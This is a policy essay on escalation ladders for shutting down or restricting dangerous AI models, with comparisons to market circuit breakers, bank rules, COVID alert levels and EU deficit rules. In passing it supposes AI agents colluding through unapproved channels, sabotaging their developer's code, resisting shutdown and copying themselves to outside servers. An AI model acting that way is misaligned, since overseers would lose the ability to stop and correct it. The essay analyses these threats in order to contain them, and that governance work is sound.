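When a model meets a trigger, its developer still has to decide how much to restrict access. If one customer is using the model to hack into hospitals, the developer could cut off that customer in minutes, or withdraw the model from everyone, including the hospitals' security staff. A ladder should specify in advance which restriction applies and the conditions for restoring access.

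*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offered developers an early toolkit of responses for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, and a procedure for using it. The procedure, which Neilon summarises in *From Crisis to Control* (2024), has four stages: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover and follow up. Most of the work comes in the first stage, when staff identify likely threats, choose triggers such as unusual patterns of use, and write a playbook that gives everyone a role. The paper left out models that anyone can download, because a developer could hardly enforce restrictions on them.

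### From one agent to the whole model

OpenAI's and Anthropic's October 2026 submissions to California also covered the levels at which a stop should work. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, OpenAI disliked the word "switch" because no single button would work for every AI system. Depending on the emergency, somebody might have to stop a training run, isolate an agent, revoke its access to tools or the network, or suspend a service. Anthropic preferred the term "circuit breaker" for a mechanism that can contain a problem at the level of one agent, one customer, one deployment environment or the whole model.

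The table lists the main measures from narrowest to broadest. The times are rough estimates for a developer that has already built the controls.

| Measure | Delay before it works | Harm to legitimate users | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one agent | Seconds, once somebody notices the problem | One task stops, perhaps half finished | Restart the agent |
| Cut off a customer | Minutes, once staff know which customer | Everyone who relies on that customer's service | Restore the account |
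| Remove tools or network access | Minutes | Products that need the model to act stop working, but people can still ask it questions | Reconnect the tools |
| Limit users | Hours if the developer has already vetted people, weeks if it hasn't | Everyone not yet vetted | Widen access again, group by group |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every customer | Restore access, though some customers will have left |
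| Stop internal deployment | Minutes to hours | Mostly the developer's own staff, including those working on a repair | Restore access |
| Stop training | Minutes to stop, but months before it changes which models people can use | Customers get the next model later | Resume from the last saved copy |

Narrow measures, such as suspending one agent or cutting off one customer, cause little disruption but work only if the problem is narrow too. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools to work through a task. Suspending it leaves every other copy running, and they may do the same thing if they get the same task. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing, after the attack on Hugging Face, that capable agents could now "collaborate through unapproved channels". Stopping only the first agent to misbehave would leave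 its collaborators running. Cutting off a customer has a similar weakness, since a determined attacker can open another account.

Removing tools is a useful middle step against dangers such as hacking, because a model has to run code and reach a network to break into computers. It is nearly useless when the danger is that a model will explain how to make a poison, since the model only has to answer a question. A ladder for biological weapons should therefore go from filters straight to limits on who can use the model.

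How well a developer can restrict users in an emergency depends on what it already knows about them. In June 2026, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so all users lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that security companies, among others, were annoyed. A developer can reduce the disruption by keeping an older model ready to take over.

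The last two measures in the table deal with different dangers from the ones above them. Withdrawing a model protects the public from misuse but doesn't prevent the model from sabotaging its developer's own code. Stopping internal deployment would prevent that sabotage, but the public remains exposed if customers keep their access. Stopping training reduces neither danger immediately, because the existing model is still as dangerous, but it prevents a more dangerous successor. A ladder that ranks these measures on a single scale may therefore prescribe a severe measure that doesn't address the problem, so it is safer to write a separate sequence for each danger.

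#### Who can pull which lever

Accounts of what Anthropic wants seem to conflict. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company opposes any requirement to build kill switches that can shut down an entire model and argues that disabling an agent or cutting off a customer would be more effective. But the Russian account of the same letter lists the whole model among the levels at which a circuit breaker should act.

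The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic objects to the legal duty and not to the ability to shut down a model. It plainly has that ability, since it switched off two models within hours in June. But the objection is hard to reconcile with its proposal that a court should be able to suspend a model, because a court order is of little use if the developer has never built the means to carry it out. Targeted measures will usually be better, but they are also the most likely to fail when a developer has lost control, which is the case a kill switch is meant for.

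OpenAI added that whoever controls the relevant operation should be responsible for stopping a system, whether the developer, the company that supplies the computing power or the business that has built a product on the model. This is sensible, because a bank that gives an agent the passwords to its systems can revoke them faster than OpenAI can, but it risks each party waiting for another to act. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the same Russian report, thought that independent overseers should examine a developer's failures to act as well as its actions.

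California's Government Operations Agency similarly described a multi-layered system of intervention rather than an on-off switch in its November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, Newsweek reports. Developers would prepare with cloud companies to halt training, disable agents and limit access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent technical bodies would regularly test these procedures and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. That check matters because every delay in the table above assumes that the model does not resist. The developer would act first, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain a grave danger.

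### Why nobody can recall released weights

All these measures depend on somebody controlling the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts itself: monitor, slow or cut off people's use of it, repair its safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. The developer loses all these powers over downloaded copies.

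The person who has the copy can retrain it, strip out its safeguards, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and pass it on, all without the developer finding out. Lermen and colleagues, cited by Toh and Jain, undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Test results for the original model are therefore weak evidence of how modified versions will behave. People have also used a developer's retraining service to remove a closed model's safeguards, but there the developer can notice and revoke the retrained model.

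A developer can ask a website to take the weights down. This makes them harder to find, which may be worth doing in the first hours, but it doesn't delete existing copies. Anyone who has one can upload it again under another name. OpenAI and California's agency both acknowledged that independent copies are hard to disable. The same is true of stolen weights, except that the thief has a reason to keep the copy secret.

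For an open-weight model, every step of the ladder that restricts use has to come before publication. The developer could serve the model from its own computers for six months, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights only if nothing serious happened. But that trial can't show what people will be able to do with the model two years later, when they have better tools. Toh and Jain conclude that the most capable models should not be downloadable at all, while models for teaching should be as open as possible. They concede that open weights bring real benefits, including private use, independent auditing and support for neglected languages. They don't establish how capable a model must be before the risks outweigh those benefits, which is the subject of much of the dispute over open models.

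### Matching measures to levels

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers, which are levels of expected harm with responses attached. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of deciding which measures belong to which tier.

One option is a risk budget. The developer estimates the percentage chance that its model might cause a given amount of damage, and how much each measure would reduce that chance. It can then choose any combination of measures that brings the model down to an acceptable risk tier, with outside auditors checking the calculations.

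Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of enabling a $1 billion attack, an expected loss of $20 million, and that the limit is $10 million. These numbers are invented. Restricting the model to vetted users would cut the risk by 40 percent, to $12 million, and removing its network access would cut it by 30 percent, to $14 million. Neither is enough alone. If they work independently, both together bring the expected loss down to

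$$\$20\text{ million}\times0.6\times0.7=\$8.4\text{ million},$$

and the developer may proceed. But perhaps the attackers who need network access are the same people whom vetting would keep out. Then the combination achieves no more than vetting does, the expected loss stays at $12 million, and the developer has released a model that should have stayed restricted.

The other approach is for a regulator to prescribe measures for each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is young, or if regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. They say protection against theft, in particular, may be worth requiring at any price. But a risk budget rewards a developer for inventing a cheaper safeguard.

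They treat the choice as partly political. It also depends on how quickly the step must be taken. A developer preparing a release has months to work out a risk budget and defend it to an auditor, but someone dealing with a break-in doesn't have that time and needs a fixed list. The timing of a measure can also rule it out. Filters can wait until the model is nearly finished, but protection against theft has to be in place when training starts, so the developer must assign the model to a provisional tier based on a forecast.

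A model can also move to a higher tier after release without changing. Someone may discover a new jailbreak, a skilled criminal group may take an interest in the model, or better software around it may give it abilities that its first tests missed. Caputo and colleagues would then have the developer add measures until the model was back below the threshold. They warn that as long as attackers can remove or get around safeguards, an extremely capable model may be unacceptable whatever its developer adds, and that in that case nobody should deploy it.

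### When to skip steps

A plan should let officials skip steps whenever the next one would probably fail and there would be no time to try another. If a model is copying itself to outside servers, for example, and an official starts by asking for weekly tests, the model will be out of reach before the results arrive.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let $c_1$ be the cost of a mild measure and $c_2$ the cost of a severe one that would certainly work. Let $q$ be the chance that the mild measure fails and $H$ the harm done before anyone can correct the mistake. Going straight to the severe measure is worthwhile if

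$$qH>c_2-c_1.$$

Suppose cutting off a suspicious customer costs $100,000, and withdrawing the model for a day costs $20 million. If a failed cutoff would lead to $1 billion of damage, the developer should go straight to withdrawal once the chance of failure exceeds about 2 percent. If it would lead to $10 million of damage, the developer should never skip the cutoff, because withdrawal costs more than the harm it prevents.

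Nobody will know $q$ or $H$ with any precision during an incident, so the formula is more useful for showing who should not do the calculation alone. The company bears most of $c_2$ while other people suffer most of $H$, so a manager who considers only the company's interests will skip too rarely. That is a reason to specify some cases in the plan beforehand. The three events that Gomez and Machado would escalate at once, such as the theft of dangerous weights, are a good starting list, because the harm in each may become irreversible before anyone can measure it.

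Drafting matters here. If step 4 of a plan applies "when step 3 has failed", nobody can order it until step 3 has had time to fail. Each step needs its own trigger, and the plan needs a clause that allows a jump in cases its writers did not foresee. It might read:

> The head of safety may order any measure on this ladder without first ordering a milder one, if a listed event has occurred or if milder measures would probably not contain the danger in time. The order takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the board extends it. Within 24 hours, the head of safety must record the evidence and explain why each milder measure would not have been enough.

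California's proposal reaches the same result with a different rule. Officials ordering a halt would have to use the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An official could therefore go straight to a full shutdown if nothing less would be enough. The rule's weakness is that the developer can always claim a lesser measure would have been enough. The words "in time" in the clause above are meant to limit that argument, because a narrower measure that needs a week of engineering isn't a real alternative during an attack.

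Developers should be allowed to skip steps only when tightening restrictions. When the danger recedes, restoring access one step at a time lets the developer find out whether its repair works while relatively few people depend on it.

### The waiting period, and what delay buys

Anthropic's waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to build more capable ones. Customers and most staff can still use the model. The period lasts 14 days, and the company has adopted it as an experiment. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes legislation that would let a qualified agency substantially extend an initial period of 60 to 90 days.

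Amodei was looking for the point at which to restrict the use of models in AI research. AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters data, and banning that would be absurd. But a ban that applied only once a model could build its successor, which would build another, with no human involved or able to follow the work, might come too late. A waiting period delays all research tasks, so no one has to define which ones are dangerous.

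The amount of time it buys depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which staff can go on using. If the new model makes research $g$ times as fast, then during a wait of $W$ days the staff do only $W/g$ days' worth of work at the new speed, and they fall behind by

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right).$$

A 14-day wait for a model that makes research 20 percent faster delays research by a little over two days, so six such generations would delay it by two weeks. If each model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay it by seven days. The measure therefore slows research most when progress is speeding up most, which is what its supporters want. This calculation ignores other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, even staff who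 gave up AI completely for 14 days would lose only about a week.

The AI Futures Project estimated in much more detail how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to the automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of white-collar work |
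| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks |
| Delay of six weeks to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |

Each day of waiting delays the earlier milestone by about a day and the later one by up to two. Holding pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a day adds only an hour or two of delay, probably because research continues during the hold. When the run starts, it uses whatever better methods the staff have found in the meantime, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

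These figures are medians from very wide distributions, and Lifland describes the uncertainty about the 60-to-90-day estimates as high and some of the assumptions as generous. In the model, the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid such a rule by releasing many individually insignificant updates. The 14-day estimate also assumes that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, which a company running an experiment has not promised. Both differences would make the real delay shorter. However, Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay for the pretraining run. The AI Futures Project, which built the model, wants a far greater slowdown than Amodei does, although it did judge the waiting period to be a promising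 idea.

Delay also gives a company time to make a model safer, a benefit that an estimate of arrival dates leaves out. Anthropic says that postponing its pretraining run let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. We can't tell from that number alone how many were serious. But if even a few dozen were, the six-week delay could have made dangerous AI much harder to steal, even though it barely changed when such AI will arrive. The 14 days also improve safety if the company uses them to test the model before it has had any chance to tamper with its successor. The announced commitment doesn't require Anthropic to do this testing.

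An inspector enforcing the waiting period could easily find out when a model finished training, but less easily whether an engineer had used it during that period to fix a fault in the software that trains the next one. And if a developer releases the model to the public during the waiting period, a competitor that hasn't agreed to wait may be able to use it for research immediately. California's agency focused on computing power instead. Al Bayan reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated research, and that the authorities could limit it if the risk were catastrophic.

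In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP propose five tests for any measure of this kind. Among other things, it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and do little harm if the feared risks never appear. A waiting period does well on both, since customers don't have to wait for anything. The IFP team also wants to avoid systematically putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, but a voluntary waiting period has that effect. The team remains unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the downsides.

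### Lifting a restriction

If the same threshold imposes and lifts a restriction, small changes in a test score will switch the restriction on and off. This could happen if a developer scored a model's danger every week on a hypothetical scale, restricted the model at 50, and lifted the restriction whenever the score fell below 50.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
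| Score | 48 | 51 | 49 | 52 | 47 |
| Single threshold of 50 | Open | Restricted | Open | Restricted | Open |
| Restrict at 50, reopen after four weeks below 40 | Open | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

The single threshold causes four changes in five weeks, though the model may not have changed. Customers can't plan around such frequent changes, and the staff who have to make them will soon look for excuses not to. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a step cause only one change. Engineers call this hysteresis and build it into thermostats so that a boiler doesn't start and stop every few seconds.

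The gap between the thresholds should depend on how noisy the test is. Suppose the true danger stays at 50 and the scores follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 5. Under the single threshold, each score is as likely to fall below 50 as above it, so the restriction changes about 26 times a year. Under the separate thresholds, about 2.3 percent of scores fall below 40, and the chance of four in a row is less than one in a million. If a repair brings the true danger down to 30, the next four scores will all fall below 40 about 91 percent of the time. The drawback for the company and its customers is about a month of extra restriction. These figures assume that the errors are independent from week to week, which, as with repeated capability tests, they probably aren't.

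Because of the gap between the thresholds, a model that settles at 45 after its repair will stay restricted practically forever, although a new model with the same score would never have been restricted. Similarly, the colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States introduced in 2002 never fell to either of its two lowest levels. A plan can avoid this by setting a date on which somebody has to review the restriction even if the score hasn't changed.

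Automatic expiry goes further by ending the restriction on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This suits a measure that an official has ordered on weak evidence, but it works badly for a proven danger, because a developer who controls the logs can hand them over slowly until time runs out. One remedy is to pause the countdown until the investigators have what they asked for. Anthropic's waiting period, in its simplest form, has the same weakness because it ends after 14 days whatever the tests have found. If staff discover on the thirteenth day that the model sabotages code, they will need another rule to keep it away from its successor. By contrast, Amodei has said he will extend the company's delay to pretraining if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

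Choosing a date also means deciding who has to prove what. When the evidence is unclear, the restriction continues if the developer must show that the model is safe, but ends if the person who imposed it must show that the danger remains. Caputo and colleagues would demand more of the developer at more severe tiers. They want each tier to include a safety buffer, a margin that keeps a borderline model from being placed in too low a tier because of a measurement error. Higher tiers would have larger buffers and require stronger proof from anyone who wanted to shrink them.

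A developer should have to show that it has dealt with an established danger before a restriction is lifted, but this would be harsh if an official had halted its model on a hunch. The burden of proof can instead shift as the facts come in. An order could rest on suspicion alone for the first 72 hours, then lapse unless the official who issued it showed an independent reviewer that the danger was real. If the official did so, the restriction would stay until the developer showed that it had dealt with the danger.

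Under California's proposal, officials would withdraw a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, UA.News reports, and the state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance. A developer could go to court while the order was in force. But an imminent danger can pass without anyone removing its cause. If a model has stopped attacking a power grid because engineers disconnected it, officials should replace the order with a milder restriction, such as limiting the model to vetted customers and denying it network access, until the developer can explain why the attack happened.

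## Have staged systems in other fields held under pressure?

Stock exchanges, bank regulators and governments used staged restrictions long before AI developers wrote any, and crises have tested several of these systems. The five cases here are stock-market halts, American bank rules, New Zealand's COVID-19 alert levels, the European Union's deficit rules and the American terrorism alert system. In each case, officials agreed on the steps before they needed them, though in New Zealand they did so only a few days before.

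### Stock-market halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. The next year American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that stop trading across the whole market when an index falls a set amount from the previous day's close. A very fast fall can use up the available buyers, and a pause gives more buyers time to arrive.

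The present rules have three steps, measured on the S&P 500, a broader index of about 500 companies.

| Fall since the previous close | What the exchanges do |
|---|---|
| 7% | Stop trading for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same |
| 20% | Stop trading for the rest of the day |

Trading halts automatically, without a decision by any official. A computer system receives a new value of the index every second, and once the index has fallen 7 percent, the system sends a message that leads the exchanges to stop trading in every stock. Reopening is also automatic and begins after 15 minutes, regardless of how anyone judges the news.

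The US stock market's circuit breaker halted trading at its 7 percent step on four days in March 2020, as investors panicked about the pandemic. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the exchanges opened.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

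The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the exchanges halted all of the more than 9,000 stocks in time. Every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices were then less volatile. The group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Research by the exchanges' trade body, reported by DerivSource, similarly found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

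Both verdicts come from people with a stake in the system. The working group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and was advised by firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities. The rule also makes halts mandatory, so there are no similar days without a halt to compare with these four. There is therefore much better evidence that the halts happened on time than that they helped.

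The timing of the halts had small faults. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the index, halted trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. It was about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the gaps. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades. But the operators had practised. The industry ran tests four times a year, and a task force had begun reviewing the rules in late 2019, before the pandemic. The exchanges made the rules permanent in 2022. According to the SEC, the American markets regulator, their revised proposal also required them to join industry-wide tests and to publish an analysis for the regulator after any future halt.

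The triggers had taken decades to get right. In 1988 the exchanges set them at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then 12 and 19 percent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage of the index. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but prices kept rising. On 27 October 1997 they halted trading at 2:36 p.m. after a fall of only 4.54 percent, which the market had equalled on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the Dow had lost another 200 points and the exchanges had closed for the day.

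SEC staff concluded that the triggers were far too low. In April 1998 the exchanges replaced them with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. The present levels date from 2012. The exchanges revised the steps repeatedly, sometimes after a bad day and sometimes to keep up with rising prices, but never during a crash. In the 32 years before March 2020, they used the system on only one day.

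### China's four days, and the magnet effect

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on the first trading day of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, trading in Shanghai and Shenzhen would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index rose or fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

China's stock exchanges used both steps of their circuit breaker on its first day, Monday 4 January 2016. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 1:13 p.m., and the index soon fell to the second trigger after trading resumed. On Thursday 7 January, the index hit the second trigger one minute after the restart, DW reported, and the exchanges closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

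A common explanation is the magnet effect, the claim that a nearby halt makes traders sell sooner and so brings the halt on. Imagine a trader who must sell some shares today, perhaps to repay a loan, and expects to get a better price by waiting an hour. Let $c$ be the expected gain from waiting, $L$ the cost of being stuck with the shares overnight, and $p$ the chance that the market closes first. The trader should sell at once if

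$$pL>(1-p)c.$$

With a hypothetical gain of $1,000 and cost of $20,000, the trader stops waiting and sells once the chance of closure reaches about 5 percent. Each sale pushes the index closer to the trigger, which raises that chance for the other traders.

By this reasoning, China's rules were unusually dangerous. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the rest of the day, so $p$ and $L$ were both high. In the United States, the index has to fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second, which lasts only 15 minutes. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) also complained that China's triggers were too low and too close together.

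The Chinese evidence is consistent with the magnet effect but doesn't prove it, because a panicking market can easily fall another two percentage points on bad news alone. The regulator's spokesman denied that the mechanism was the main cause of the slump, though he conceded that it had done more harm than good. Some later research on intraday prices found no magnet effect in China. Still, the American halt of October 1997 unfolded in almost the same way, with almost the same triggers, and many in the industry suspected at the time that the second trigger had added to the selling.

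The US trading halts of March 2020 are some evidence against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group noted that after the 7 percent halts the index fell further, to lows of between 8 and 12.2 percent, but never reached the 13 percent trigger. On 11 March it fell 6.07 percent and recovered before reaching the first trigger. The evidence is limited, however, because three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when traders had hardly had time to rush to sell. Before the other halt, on 18 March, the index approached the trigger over about two hours, without a sudden plunge. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent step, which no market fall has tested. That step is the most likely to act as a magnet because it closes the market for the day, as China's second step did.

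Chinese officials twice did everything their plan required, but this did not improve the situation. They had adopted triggers very close to those the United States had abandoned 18 years earlier.

### American bank rules since 1991

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, bank regulators had wide discretion and often acted mildly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) judged that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures they had, but the regulators preferred to work with them informally. GAO proposed tripwires that would force regulators to respond to specific unsafe practices.

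Later that year Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action". The law tied the compulsory steps to a bank's loss-absorbing capital and left regulators to decide whether to act on other weaknesses. The table gives two of the capital measures as they stood in 2011. A bank that falls short on any one measure drops to a lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
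|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators take harsher measures and can have managers dismissed |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

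The law faced no serious test until the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money, although the law's main purpose was to prevent such losses. When the study ended, another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and 30 had recovered. A further 25 banks failed without first falling into the bottom three categories.

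Failed banks that had gone through the steps cost the fund a median of 27.7 percent of their assets, against 29.1 percent for those that had not. When the auditors allowed for differences in the banks' condition, the steps seemed to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The comparison is rough, since one group had only 25 banks and they tended to be larger. Even so, the steps would have reduced losses more if the system had worked as Congress hoped.

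A review by the banking regulators' inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had mostly applied the rules appropriately, and attributed the system's weakness to its reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn. Capital is a late signal because a bank can hold bad loans for months before it has to record the losses. Of the 270 failed banks, 40 percent were already below the undercapitalised level when the rules first applied to them, so they entered the ladder partway up. Nearly half of the 270 failed after two quarters or less in the lower capital categories.

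Regulators could have acted earlier, and they often knew that something was wrong. GAO checked 252 failed banks and found that more than four in five had been on a watch list, typically for about 21 months before failure. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28 percent received none until their last 90. For later failures, those shares fell to 22 and 8 percent. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding compulsory triggers based on other signs, such as the quality of a bank's loans or its dependence on one kind of lending.

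Such triggers would have led regulators to intervene in some banks that would have survived. The auditors built a statistical model from these warning signs. By its estimates, the banks that later failed without going through the steps had, early in 2008, an average risk of about 20 percent of failing within a year, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but if the estimate was right, a regulator who intervened in every bank with a 20 percent risk would have intervened in four survivors for each failure.

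The closure rule at the top of the ladder did better than the triggers at the bottom. Federal regulators told the auditors that the rule helped state regulators close hopeless banks despite heavy pressure to wait. They also said that the 90 days' notice gave possible buyers time to inspect the books, which raised their bids. Banks also held more capital than required to stay clear of the first compulsory step. Regulators had an interest in defending their system, but these benefits are plausible, and a study of failed banks would miss the ones that extra capital had saved.

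#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 while it still ranked as well capitalised, the safest category, without passing through any of the steps between. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let the bank leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

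Silicon Valley Bank had 31 outstanding warnings from supervisors about its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks, according to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's management first but also admitted that its own supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action".

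People who agree on these facts still disagree about the remedy. After the failure, the auditors pointed out that regulators had considered but never adopted the auditors' 2011 proposal for triggers other than capital (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that regulators already had ample powers and that the danger was obvious without any complex model, since the bank was probably insolvent at market prices by early March. He is right about the powers, but the same regulators had left similar ones unused in 2008, and his argument gives little reason to expect better next time. An extra trigger would at least have forced a response, if it had covered interest-rate risk.

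### COVID-19 levels

New Zealand's government announced four alert levels on Saturday 21 March 2020 and put the country at level 2. On Monday it moved to level 3 and gave two days' notice of level 4, which required everyone except essential workers to stay at home from the end of Wednesday. The government had therefore reached its top level, at enormous cost, before the country's first COVID-19 death, which a timeline from the prime minister's department, DPMC (2023), dates to 29 March.

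New Zealand's COVID-19 restrictions were cumulative, so level 4 included everything in the levels below (New Zealand Government, 2020). Level 3 served mainly as a warning to get ready for level 4, and ministers moved to level 4 without waiting to see whether level 3 worked.

The plan was only four days old, so it can't explain much of this speed. *What happened*, by the New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General, reports that officials ran simulation exercises from early March, and that modelling showed hospitals would not cope if the virus spread. In the middle of the month, the prime minister announced that the country would "go hard and early". Ministers had largely made their decision by the time the levels were introduced, and the levels gave the public a simple explanation of it.

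The haste led to a legal mistake. In August 2020 a court ruled that the first nine days of the lockdown had been justified but unlawful, because officials had not issued a valid order to enforce it, although they could have. More preparation might have caught the mistake. It did not weaken the lockdown in practice, but a better-funded or less cooperative public might have challenged the lockdown during those nine days.

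Ministers in New Zealand weighed eight factors, four of them about health, when deciding whether to change the COVID-19 alert level, and no number triggered a change automatically. They could respond to new facts within hours. The New Zealand Cabinet Office's *COVID-19 Resurgence* (2021) records an example from a small outbreak in Auckland in March 2021. The director-general of health first advised waiting until 6 a.m. on Saturday 13 March to move to level 1, so that a full 14 days would have passed since the latest case was discovered. After the people exposed at a gym all tested negative, he advised that the government could safely move about 30 hours sooner.

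The same freedom worked less well once the strategy was failing. New Zealand's ministers had raised the levels quickly, but they were slow to lower them. In 2020 the government aimed to eliminate the virus, but the Delta variant made that impossible in Auckland in late 2021. Hunt (2026) reports in *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government’s response slow, but balanced* that an official inquiry found the decisions about levels did not clearly reflect this. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports the inquiry's finding that Auckland's lockdown lasted longer than necessary. An earlier phase of the inquiry had praised the levels as a "world-leading and innovative communication and policy tool", but criticised the lack of long-term planning and the delay in leaving the elimination strategy (RNZ, 2024).

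The top tier of England's Covid restrictions was too weak. On 12 October 2020 the British government announced three tiers, to be applied area by area. That evening Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he was not confident that the top tier's basic measures would be enough. Ministers then argued with Greater Manchester's leaders for more than a week about money for local businesses and workers before imposing the top tier there.

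Within weeks the government replaced the tiers with a national lockdown, from 5 November to 2 December. It then brought them back in a stricter form, but on 19 December, with a new variant spreading, it announced a fourth tier under which people had to stay at home. The new tier applied from the next morning to London and much of the south-east and east of England, and ended millions of people's Christmas plans. On 4 January 2021 the prime minister announced another national lockdown.

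Unlike the companies that loosened their AI policies, ministers in England rewrote their plan to make it stricter. They had agreed on a top step that many of their advisers doubted, and had to improvise a harsher one when hospitals were already filling up.

### The European deficit rules

European Union countries agreed in the 1990s to keep annual budget deficits within 3 percent of national income. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 set out steps for a country that exceeded this limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would report on the deficit. Finance ministers would then vote on whether it was excessive and, if so, recommend a correction. If a country in the euro area did too little, ministers could say so publicly, give it formal notice to take particular measures, and finally demand a deposit of up to 0.5 percent of its national income a year, which could become a fine.

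Germany had pushed hard for strict deficit rules, but in 2003 ministers found that both it and France had excessive deficits. That autumn the Commission concluded that neither country was doing enough and recommended moving both towards formal notice. On 25 November 2003 the recommendations fell short of the required two-thirds of the weighted votes. A country could not vote on its own case, but France could vote on Germany's and Germany on France's. Ministers instead adopted conclusions that put the procedure on hold and accepted the two governments' promises to get below the deficit limit by 2005. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain had wanted the procedure to continue.

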